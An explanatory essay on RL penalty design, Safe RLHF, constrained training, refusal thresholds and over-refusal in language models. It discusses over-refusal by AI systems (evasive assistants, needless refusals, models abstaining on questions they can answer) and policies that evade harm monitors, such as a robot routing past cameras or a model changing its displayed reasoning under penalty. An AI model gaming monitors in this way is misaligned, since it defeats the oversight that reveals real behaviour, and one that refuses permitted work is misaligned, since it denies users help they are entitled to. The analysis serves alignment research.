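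A penalty can also depend on whether anyone detects the harm. Suppose cameras record every broken vase on the delivery robot's usual routes, and the designers subtract 100 points for each recorded breakage. The robot can instead go through a storeroom, where the delivery is worth 9 and the chance of breaking a vase is 8%, but the cameras record only one breakage in ten. The short route scores 5, the long route 6, and the storeroom 9 − 100 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 8.2. The robot therefore takes the storeroom route and breaks more vases than it did with no penalty, while its recorded breakage rate, 0.8%, is lower than on the long route.

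Raising the penalty to 1,000 doesn't help, because the long route then scores −3, staying put scores 0, and the storeroom route scores 1. The robot can learn to take the storeroom route without any concept of a camera, since training favors the route with fewer recorded breakages. Similarly, there is evidence that penalizing a language model's visible reasoning can change the reasoning it displays more than its behavior.

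A learned judge of harm doesn't solve this, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge, as *RLVP* notes. Harm graders for language models also make mistakes. Fixed rules that a program checks are harder to exploit, but they cover only the harms that someone thought to write down. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change that the user hadn't authorized, such as editing the wrong item. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous. It was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, so rewarding success alone would fully reward about one harmful run for every seven clean ones.

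That benchmark evaluated finished models, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that most work on side effects in language-model agents has done the same. There is much less evidence on what happens when developers train such agents with penalties for side effects.

### Ranking the task above its side effects

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a method that puts the task first but lets the system give up a stated amount of task value, called the slack, to reduce side effects. The method picks the least harmful policy that stays within the slack, which avoids having to set how much task value a unit of harm is worth.

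The delivery robot's best task value is 10. With a slack of 3, it can choose any option worth at least 7, so it takes the long route. With a slack of 2, only the short route qualifies. A slack of 10 would let it stay put, so the slack has to be small enough to rule that out. Then even a badly inflated estimate of harm can't make the robot idle.

The method finds the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by solving the task twice, once with every action available and once without the harmful ones. The slack is the difference in task value between the two solutions. In the building with a vase-free courtyard worth 6, the slack is 10 − 6 = 4. If the system can't do the task without side effects, the user has to choose a slack. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an everyday example of such a choice, which is to arrive at most 20% later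 than the fastest possible time.

In a task with many decisions, the planning method behind this approach limits the loss at each decision to (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the total slack, so that the discounted sum of the losses can't exceed δ. With γ at 0.95 and δ at 3, the limit is 0.15 per decision. This rules out any single detour that loses 3, even though that loss is within the total slack. Programs that ignore the limit can still be useful, but they don't have the same guarantee. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends ranked objectives with tolerances from planning to systems that learn by trial and error.

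Saisubramanian and colleagues tested their method on pushing a box without dirtying a rug and driving without splashing pedestrians. The system first had to learn which actions caused harm. Side effects fell greatly when it learned from 500 answers by a simulated overseer, which gave either exact penalties or strict approvals and disapprovals. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about situations the demonstrator never entered. The system also did worse when its description of the world left out details such as the floor surface. An ordinary weighted penalty did poorly with a learned estimate of harm, but with a perfect estimate it sometimes came close to the best possible result.

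The method can also waste task value. If the long route had a 4.9% risk instead of 1%, a robot with a slack of 3 would still take it, giving up 3 units to lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. That is 3,000 units per vase saved. A slack limits only the loss of task value, so with a slack of 2 the robot takes the short route however valuable the vase is. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore restrict the method to harms that are undesirable but tolerable.

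## Can a fixed penalty do the work of a limit on harm?

A slack limits how much task value a system may give up. Designers can instead limit the harm and let the system collect as much task value as it can within that limit. Such a constraint suits cases where an owner or regulator can say how much harm is acceptable but not what a unit of harm is worth. If V(π) is the expected task value of a policy π, H(π) is its expected harm and d is the limit, the constrained problem is

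maximize V(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d

The usual way to solve this in training is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty. It works with the expression

V(π) − λ[H(π) − d]

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty weight that can't go below zero. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current weight and adjusting the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[H(π) − d])

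Here η is a step size. The weight rises while harm is above the limit and falls while harm is below it.

The term λd is the same for every policy, so this method improves the policy by training it on the penalized reward r − λc. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a language model, subtracting the current multiplier times the harm score from each response's reward. Like a fixed penalty, the Lagrangian method therefore changes which policy is best, but people state the limit and training finds the weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the special case where η is zero, so the weight stays at its starting value.

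### A 3% limit for the delivery robot

Suppose the delivery robot's owners will accept a broken vase on 3% of trips. The short route (worth 10, with a 5% risk) is over the limit, and the long route (worth 7, with a 1% risk) is under it. The best policy is to choose between them by flipping a coin before each trip. Its average value is 8.5 and its average risk is exactly 3%.

A fixed weight can't reliably produce this policy. At a weight of 75, both routes score 6.25, and so does every mix of them, including the coin flip (8.5 − 75 × 0.03 = 6.25), so the coin flip has no advantage over the other options. At any other weight, one of the two routes scores higher than the coin flip.

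The same tie affects the Lagrangian method. Suppose η is 500 and the robot finds the best route for the current weight in each round of training. The weight starts at zero, so the robot takes the short route, and the weight rises by 500 × 0.02 = 10 per round. When the weight reaches 80, the robot switches to the long route, the weight falls to 70, and the robot switches back. It then keeps alternating, with an average value of 8.5 and an average risk of 3% over many rounds. But if the designers stop training and deploy the latest policy, it will either break the limit on average or give up 1.5 more units of value than necessary.

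In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that with the right weight on a constraint (its multiplier), the best policies that satisfy the constraint always get the highest score, but other policies can tie with them. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and otherwise maximize its time in the hallway between them. If both rooms have weights below 1, the agent spends half its time in the hallway, which leaves too little for the rooms. If one room's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays in that room forever. When both weights are exactly 1, every possible policy gets the same score.

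Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to adjust the multiplier after training. The agent learns what to do at every value of the multiplier, which then tracks how far the agent has fallen short of the limits. A delivery robot built this way would switch to the long route after too many risky trips. They prove that the agent's long-run averages meet the limits and that its reward is close to the best possible.

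Other researchers try to stop the switching during training. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) made the multiplier respond to the size of the current violation and how fast it was changing, as well as to past violations. This damped the swings and reduced violations during training. But according to *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), these controllers still need retuning for each new environment.

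A KL penalty removes the tie, because it makes one mix better than all the others at each weight. If the robot's starting policy took each route half the time, the coin flip would be the best policy at a weight of 75 with a KL penalty. The designers would still have to find that weight.

### What randomizing changes

Suppose the building also has a side entrance, and a delivery through it is worth 8 and carries a 3% risk. For a robot that must always use the same route, the side entrance is the best choice within the limit. But no fixed weight would make the robot choose it, because it beats the short route only at weights above 100 and the long route only at weights below 50.

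If the side entrance were worth 9, it would be the best choice at any weight between 50 and 100. If it were worth less than 8.5, which is what the coin flip earns at the same risk, no fixed weight would select it. In general, a fixed weight can select a policy only if no mix of other policies gets more value from the same harm. On a graph of value against harm, such policies lie on the outer edge, and a fixed weight cannot select a policy in a dent below that edge.

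Randomizing fills in the dents. A robot that may flip a coin has no use for a side entrance worth 8, because the coin flip earns 8.5. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, use this idea to prove that the best value under a constraint equals the lowest result, over all weights, of

(best penalized score at weight λ) + λd

For the robot, this sum is 9 at a weight of 50, 8.5 at 75 and 9 at 100, so the lowest is 8.5, the value of the coin flip. The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy whose harm is strictly below the limit. The proof shows that for any two policies and any weighted average of them, a third policy has exactly that average value and average harm.

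This result nearly holds for a neural network flexible enough to imitate any policy. It can fail when a limit has to hold across a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a worked example.

### When no fixed weight works

Designers can't always randomize. In most deep learning, training produces a single network, and nobody wants to choose between two networks at random. Ramirez and colleagues use a one-dimensional problem to show what can go wrong. The task is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that minimizes the loss, cos x, while keeping sin x, which represents harm, within a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where the loss is about 0.87.

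A fixed penalty of weight c turns this into minimizing cos x + c sin x. That curve is higher in the middle than a straight line between its ends, so its lowest point is always at one end:

- If c is below 1, the lowest point is x = π/2, where the loss is 0 but harm is 1, twice the limit.
- If c is above 1, it is x = 0, where harm is 0 but the loss is 1.
- If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie, and the right answer still scores worse than both.

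Every fixed weight therefore either violates the limit or reduces harm further than the limit requires. The basic Lagrangian method also fails here, because x either oscillates or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues got the right answer at every limit they tested, but only after damping the multiplier's updates. If the limit applied to average harm and random choice were allowed, choosing each end half the time would give a harm of 0.5 and lower the loss from 0.87 to 0.5. The example therefore matters most when the designers need a single, predictable solution.

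### Finding the weight

Even when a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits using at most half of its connections. They needed seven runs, each with a different fixed penalty weight, to get within one percentage point of that target. The first two runs left 85% and 25% of the connections in place. Constrained training can reach such a target in one run. In this case, though, removing too many connections barely reduced training accuracy, which was 99.97% for the network with 25% of its connections and 99.99% for the one that hit the target.

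Overshooting hurt performance more in their other experiment. A simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two classes while giving the first class an average probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 values, from 0 to 100, as fixed weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the fixed weights gave 70%. The closest gave 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%.

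The multiplier settled at about 1.83, between two of the fixed weights Ramirez and colleagues had tried, 1 and 2.15. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked. The experiment therefore shows only that a step size was much easier to choose than a weight.

A weight that works for one task may also be wrong for another. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the rule of keeping 75% of the return gave a ceiling of 1 in a simple navigation task, 10 in two other simulated tasks and 30 in another two.

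Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit makes designers more accountable. Anyone can check whether a robot breaks vases on more than 3% of its trips, and raising the limit to 4% is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight can allow the same increase in breakage while looking like routine tuning.

Some critics of fixed penalties concede that a penalty may be the better choice when the goal is to discourage harm rather than keep it below a clear threshold. They also acknowledge that fixed penalties are simple and often work well enough, while constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and fixing that adds more settings. A network that meets a limit on its training data may also break it on new data, although a network trained with a fixed penalty can have the same problem.

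A limit can also miss easy reductions in harm that a fixed weight would achieve. Suppose the long route's value rises to 9.9. Taking it would now give up only 2.5 units of value per vase saved, but a robot with a 3% limit still takes the short route half the time, because it gains nothing by breaking fewer vases than the limit allows. A robot with a fixed weight of 100 takes the long route and breaks fewer vases. If building work instead lowers the long route's value to 4, the same weight lets the risk rise to 5%, because it fixes how much value the robot will give up to save a vase, not how many vases break. The limit keeps the risk at 3%, and the multiplier rises to 150.

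### A penalty only above the limit

A fixed weight can enforce a limit if the penalty applies only to the excess. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train language models to maximize

V(π) − λ × max(0, H(π) − d)

With a limit of 3% and a weight of 100, the delivery robot's short route scores 10 − 100 × 0.02 = 8, the long route scores 7 and the coin flip scores 8.5. The coin flip is now the single best policy. As with the finite penalties for failure, it stays the best at any weight above 75 because it never incurs the penalty.

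Pandit and colleagues state that average harm will exceed the limit by at most ε if the penalty weight λ is at least R/ε, where rewards lie between −R and R. Their argument requires twice that weight, because two policies' rewards can differ by 2R. In their experiments, they used a moderate weight instead of calculating one. During training, the penalty is fully on when average harm is above the limit and off when it is below, so it has the abrupt switch that Hazra and colleagues blamed for unstable training.

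In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues instead penalize each run whose total harm exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty weight keeps average harm within the limit. In a small example with three paths, a weight of 1.1 was enough, while an ordinary penalty needed 2.6 because it also penalized the safe path for harm that the limit allowed.

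This method would not make the delivery robot flip a coin, whatever the penalty's weight. On a single trip the vase either breaks or doesn't, so every breakage exceeds a limit of 0.03 and incurs the penalty. The method therefore works the same way as an ordinary penalty.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known use of the Lagrangian method in a language model. They had workers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each one safe or unsafe. They used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness, which supplied the task reward, and a separate cost model for harm. The cost model was trained to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero.

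Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that, so they instead limited the average cost to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Before the second and third rounds, they also searched for prompts that still led to harmful answers and added them to the training set.

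The share of responses to the test prompts that human workers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People and GPT-4, an OpenAI model used as a second judge, also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also added new prompts and new human judgements.

The researchers tested the multiplier by training models with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They then used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less favored helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than the adjusted multiplier did.

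This result is weaker evidence against fixed weights than it seems. If training with an adjusted multiplier converges under a KL penalty, the final policy should also be the best policy for a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value. The adjusted multiplier may have done better because changing the weight during training helped the model learn, or because the seven fixed weights did not include the best one.

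The KL penalty's relative effect may also have differed between the two methods. Safe RLHF divides its combined reward and cost by 1 + λ, so a larger weight does not weaken that effect. The formula given for the fixed weights has no such division. If the researchers trained with it as written, a weight of 100 would also have let the model move much further from its starting point.

Dai and colleagues did not report a measure of over-refusal. The higher helpfulness ratings suggest that the model did not simply refuse everything. But many of the test prompts came from categories of harm or were attempts to provoke the model, so they provide little evidence of how it treated harmless requests. In one of the paper's examples of improvement, the final model refuses to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, although a student preparing for a debate might reasonably ask about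 them.

### When safe responses offset harmful ones

Safe RLHF limits the average cost across responses, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, their average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful.

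The researchers found the same thing in practice when they used Safe RLHF to train Llama3.2-3B, another small open model. Its average cost was −6.92, well within the limit, but 23% of its responses still had costs above zero. Their own method, RePO, penalizes only the positive costs:

| Result for Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −6.92 | −12.43 |
| Responses with a cost of zero or less | 76.74% | 91.46% |
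| Responses that GPT-4 judged safe | 45.91% | 68.60% |
| Change in average helpfulness score | −1.20 | +0.16 |

Rewarding costs below zero can also encourage needless refusals. Suppose the multiplier is 1. A direct answer has a helpfulness score of 5 and a cost of −2, and a refusal has a helpfulness score of 1 and a cost of −8. Both are safe, but the refusal gets a total of 9 and the answer gets 7. If only positive costs count, the answer gets 5 and the refusal gets 1. Peng and colleagues' main results measure average helpfulness rather than over-refusal, so they don't show how often this happens.

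### Later versions

Researchers have since changed both the kind of limit and the way training enforces it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a check designed to keep the chance of returning an unsafe model below a level the user chooses. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability.

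*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the switching problem by changing the updates to reduce oscillation. It notes that many existing guarantees cover only an average over training, while developers deploy the last version of a model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates its response.

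None of these changes helps if the cost model is wrong about what is harmful. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model rated this response unsafe. It even flagged a refusal that described an attack as "dangerous and unethical".

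Pandit and colleagues trace part of the problem to training the cost model on comparisons. When two harmless responses are compared, the model learns to score one as more harmful. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a harmless response's score above zero. They therefore trained their own cost model only on labels of safe or unsafe. It scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

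That result concerns the cost model's judgements, not how often the fine-tuned language model refuses. The labels may also encourage refusals, because they mark any response that could help a malicious user as unsafe, whatever the person asking intends. Even if training enforced the limit perfectly, it could still discourage the model from answering the novelist accurately.

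## When does a harmlessness penalty make refusal the best response?

A language model can always refuse a request, and refusing incurs almost no harm penalty. Answering nearly always carries some risk. A question about picking locks, for example, can come from a novelist or a burglar. Bai and colleagues thought that a response like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and easier to learn than being helpful.

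### The refusal threshold

Suppose a refusal scores 0, a benign answer scores b, and a harmful answer scores −L. If q is the chance that the answer is harmful, its expected score is

(1 − q)b − qL

Answering beats refusing when this is above zero, which means

q < b/(b + L)

With b = 1, a penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 10%, and a penalty of 99 gives 1%. Knox and colleagues calculated the same kind of indifference point for cars, where staying parked plays the role of refusing.

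At a penalty of 99, refusing is the best response to a request with a 2% risk, even though 98 of every 100 people who send it would do no harm with the answer. Elkan (2001) argues in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can likewise be right to decline a large credit card purchase that is probably legitimate.

The threshold also depends on how much the answer is worth. At a penalty of 9, a request whose answer is worth 0.1 instead of 1 has a threshold of about 1.1%. A reward model that gives low scores to answers about idle curiosities will therefore make the policy refuse those questions at risk levels at which it would answer more valuable requests.

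A refusal can have a positive or negative score. In Elkan's example, the bank earns 2% of a legitimate purchase and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Declining a fraudulent purchase is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and declining a legitimate one loses $20, because it annoys the customer. For a $1,000 purchase, approval is the better choice when the chance of fraud is below about 3.8%. Without the $20 loss for annoying a customer, that threshold would fall to 1.9%.

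### When the grader makes mistakes

Training penalizes answers that a grader flags, including some harmless ones. Suppose the grader flags 5% of harmless answers (an illustrative figure) and the penalty is 20. For a request known to be harmless, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which cancels the value of answering, also 1. If a flagged answer also loses its credit for helpfulness, answering averages 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, and refusing is better. Judging requests more accurately would not help, because this example already assumes that the model judges the request correctly.

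With that stricter scoring, answering is best only if the chance of a flag is below b/(b + L). When the penalty is 9, a grader that catches every harmful answer but also flags 5% of benign ones lowers the threshold on real risk from 10% to about 5.3%. With that grader, the best policy refuses everything at any penalty above 19. A grader that raises no false alarms but catches only half of the harmful answers doubles the threshold to 20% at a penalty of 9.

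But an average error rate can mislead, because graders don't make mistakes evenly. The cost model that Pandit and colleagues examined reacted to alarming words. If a 5% error rate means the grader always flags one benign request in twenty and never flags the others, refusing is best only for that one request, and answering the other nineteen keeps its full value at any penalty. If the grader reacts to the wording of the answer, the model may learn to give the same information in blander words.

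### A safe partial answer

A model can also give a partial answer instead of answering fully or refusing. If asked about the lock, it could explain how pin-tumbler locks work and what a lockpicker would feel and hear, without giving instructions. Suppose such a partial answer is always safe and is worth 0.4.

Refusing is then never the best response, because the partial answer is worth 0.4 and refusing is worth 0, whatever the person intends. Elkan gives the general rule that an option can be ignored if another is at least as good in every case. With a penalty of 9, a full answer is worth 1 − 10q, which is more than 0.4 only when q is below 6%. The partial answer therefore replaces refusals when q is above 10%, but it also replaces full answers when q is between 6% and 10%.

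If partial answers are not perfectly safe, refusal becomes the best response again at high enough risks. If a partial answer carries a tenth of the full answer's risk, its expected score is about 0.4 − 0.94q, so refusing is best once q exceeds about 43%. Grader errors also reduce the score of partial answers. At a penalty of 20, wrongly flagging 2% of them cancels their value of 0.4.

A reward that scores every incomplete answer as unhelpful removes this middle option, and refusing is then best wherever a full answer is too risky. (OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gives credit for partial answers.)

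### What a KL penalty changes

So far, the best policy switches completely from one response to another at the threshold. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without a KL penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response the probability

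starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) to the power x, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered. A score that depends only on the prompt still cancels out.

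When the only choices are to answer or refuse, the formula becomes

odds of refusing = starting odds × exp[(refusal's reward − answer's reward)/β]

With a benign answer worth 1, a penalty of 9 and β at 0.5, the best policies for two different starting models are:

| Risk of harm | Answer's expected score | Refusals if the starting model refuses 10% | Refusals if the starting model refuses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
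| 0% | 1 | 1.5% | 12% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 4% | 27% |
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 15% | −0.5 | 23% | 73% |
| 20% | −1 | 45% | 88% |
| 30% | −2 | 86% | 98% |

The refusal rate rises smoothly with risk. At a risk of 10%, the old threshold, refusing and complying earn equal rewards, so each model refuses as often as it did before training. A model that refused half of its requests before training still refuses 12% of the harmless ones afterward, even though refusing them never earns a higher reward.

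*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar smoothing in a mathematical model of training with an unreliable grader. Adding a KL penalty makes the share of bad responses settle between zero and one instead of going to either extreme.

Random refusals are a poor defence against persistent users. At a 30% risk, the first model in the table refuses 86% of the time, so someone who sends the same request ten times has about a 78% chance of getting at least one answer. A harmless user who asks only once usually gets no answer.

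In practice β is often much smaller than 0.5. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 0.001 to 0.05. At 0.05, a model that starts out refusing 10% of the time should go from 10% refusals to 90% as the risk rises from 10% to about 12.2%, nearly a sharp switch. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and thought the KL penalty probably had very little effect on most of their training.

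Even with a small β, the starting model can determine whether a safe partial answer replaces a refusal. At β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.4 for the partial answer multiplies its odds relative to refusal by exp(8), or about 3,000. If the starting model refuses 10% of the time and gives partial answers 1% of the time, the best policy gives about 300 partial answers for each refusal. If the starting model instead gives a partial answer only once in a million responses, the best policy still refuses more than 30 times for each partial answer. Developers can change this by training the model on examples of partial answers before reinforcement learning.

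### The same threshold for wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers creates the same kind of threshold, with "I don't know" in place of a refusal. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess is worth making. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and scoring a correct answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t).

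A confidence level of 90% gives a penalty of 9, the same penalty that made refusing the best response when the risk of harm was above 10%. For 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3, though the article prints 2. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a penalty of 1, which some developers use in training, sets the threshold at 50%.

A fixed penalty can produce only one threshold, which *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes as one "operating point" between accuracy and the share of questions answered. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions so that the same model can be careful on one test and guess freely on another. Some evidence suggests that models can follow such instructions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the open model Gemma 27B abstained more often as the stated threshold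 rose, though it was somewhat too cautious. With no stated threshold, it tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%.

The comparison between factual errors and harm is imperfect because harm is harder to check. A grader with an answer key can check whether a date is right, and a model may have some sense of whether it knows the date. Whether instructions for opening a lock are harmful depends on what the person does with them, which neither the model nor the grader can see. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that errors vary in seriousness, and that a model can hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question instead of saying "I don't know". Harms also vary in seriousness, so one value of L cannot represent both a burglary and an epidemic, and a model can often ask what the information is for instead of refusing.

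The training method can also change the threshold. GRPO, a common method, samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides by the group's standard deviation. Che and colleagues show that this division can remove the effect of the penalty's size when answers are rare. In a group with seven refusals and one answer, the answer counts as +2.65 after the division if it is benign and −2.65 if it is harmful, whether the penalty is 1 or 99. In such groups, training favors answering whenever the risk is below 50%, even if the designer set a penalty of 99 to get a threshold of 1%.

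### How the mix of prompts acts like a penalty weight

Suppose that 5 of every 100 people who ask how to pick a lock would use the answer to break into a house, and that nothing in the prompt shows which ones. If each harmless answer scores 1 and each harmful answer gets a penalty of 9, answering all 100 scores 95 − 45 = 50, so answering is best.

Developers often collect harmful prompts on purpose, so their training data may contain prompts from 25 would-be burglars for every 95 harmless people. Answering all of them scores 95 − 225 = −130, so refusing is best. Multiplying the number of harmful prompts by five has the same effect as raising the penalty from 9 to 45. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the effect would be the same as raising it to 171.

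Elkan proved a general version of this for programs that sort examples into two classes. If a program would normally refuse only when harm is more likely than not, training it on nine times as many harmful examples lowers its threshold for refusing to a 10% probability of harm. But he argued that changing the mix of examples has little effect on two standard learning methods. He recommended estimating the probability of harm from the original data and then applying the threshold.

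If a model could learn a separate response to every distinguishable prompt, the number of other prompts would not affect the best response to any of them. But language models use the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one prompt can change the response to another. Che and colleagues tested this with trivia questions, using a penalty for wrong answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a mix with so many hard questions that answering every question would lose points on average. They measured how often it chose to answer 500 other questions that it was good at. Within ten training steps, its median chance of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%, although it still got 94% to 97% right when made to answer.

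A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else the same. The median chance of answering stayed at 100%, so the penalties on the hard questions had caused the silence on the easy ones. The KL penalty did not prevent the silence because, as answers became rare, its pull toward the starting model weakened along with the reward signal. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model went silent in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

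Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, saw a similar effect in models that judged whether programs had bugs. A model earned a guaranteed reward for calling a program correct, or a larger reward for calling it buggy and supplying an input that exposed the bug. When they trained one model only on buggy programs, the share of correct programs that it called correct fell from 80% to zero within 30 steps. This was a single run, but it shows how a model can learn to give every program the same verdict when no training examples favor the other.

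They also trained a model on school math problems, with a penalty for wrong answers. The model got about 70% of its answers right before training, so a penalty of about 2.3 would make answering and abstaining equally good on average. At a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering. At about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of problems in both runs, although the best policy would still answer any problem it had more than a 90% chance of getting right.

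These experiments show that penalties on some prompts can stop a model from giving good answers to others. They concern wrong answers and bugs, so they don't show how often harmlessness training causes the same problem. Bai and colleagues found that an early version of their model was too cautious about sensitive questions, and partly corrected this by training on a larger share of prompts about helpfulness. In the lock example, adding harmless prompts has the same effect as lowering the penalty.

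Another remedy is to keep the decision to abstain out of training. Che and colleagues trained a model to answer every question and report its confidence, then applied a confidence threshold for abstaining only when the model was in use. The share of questions it answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose too. Applying this to harm would be harder, because developers would need a reliable estimate of harm and might not want to train a model to answer every dangerous request.

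### When refusing is correct

When the estimated risk is above the threshold, refusing is the best response under the reward, but it is correct only if the reward and the estimate are right. If a harmful answer would do a million times as much damage as a benign one does good, the threshold should be about one in a million. A model that refuses nearly all detailed questions about making a pathogen more contagious may then be doing what its designers want, even if almost everyone who asks is a student or a researcher.

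Refusing the lock question at a 5% risk is overcautious if the designers think a penalty of 9 reflects the harm. The refusal could come from a larger penalty, false alarms, or a training mix with too many burglars. It could also come from counting harm that the answer does not cause. If a burglar can find the same instructions in any library, refusing prevents little harm, and q should be the chance that the answer causes harm that would not otherwise happen.

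The formula also assumes that refusing does no damage. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are dangerous to take together, and refusing a person who means no harm is as bad as losing 2 points. With a penalty of 9 and a benign answer worth 1, answering is best until the chance that the person means harm reaches 25%, instead of 10%. A reward that scores every refusal at zero would make the model refuse between 10% and 25%, and the model's harmlessness score would not include the damage.

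## How much over-refusal has harmlessness training produced?

Published rates of over-refusal run from 0% to 100%, partly because developers trained the models differently and partly because researchers tested different requests.

### The first reports

Many early versions of the assistant that Bai and colleagues trained in 2022 gave the same exaggerated response to any question that was even slightly sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers did not report how often this happened, but they wrote that it greatly limited the models' usefulness.

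They concluded from the reward model's scores that training had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. On prompts written to provoke harm, the assistant's responses scored near the top of the range found in the human comparison data. On ordinary requests, its scores were typical of that data, so it probably still had room to improve.

The way Bai and colleagues collected judgements of harm made this worse. They continued each conversation from whichever of two responses workers picked as more harmful, so that workers could fully explore the assistant's weaknesses.

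Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data contained few examples of a good response. Suppose a worker asks for help planning a bank robbery and gets two responses, a plan and a flat "I can't answer that." The worker picks the plan as the more harmful response, so the reward model learns that the refusal is better. A third response might explain why robbery is harmful and try to talk the person out of it, but if none like it appears, the reward model can't learn that it is better than the refusal. The conversation then continues from the plan, which makes such a response even less likely in later turns. Bai and colleagues called a model that could respond in this third way a "hostage negotiator", and wrote that their data showed models only what not to do.

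Asking workers to choose the less harmful response led to mistakes in early trials, because some found it confusing to provoke harmful behavior while rewarding harmless behavior. The researchers recommended that others ask workers to choose the best response and give them clearer instructions.

### What Constitutional AI changed

Later that year, many of the same researchers wrote in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) that the earlier assistant was evasive because workers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

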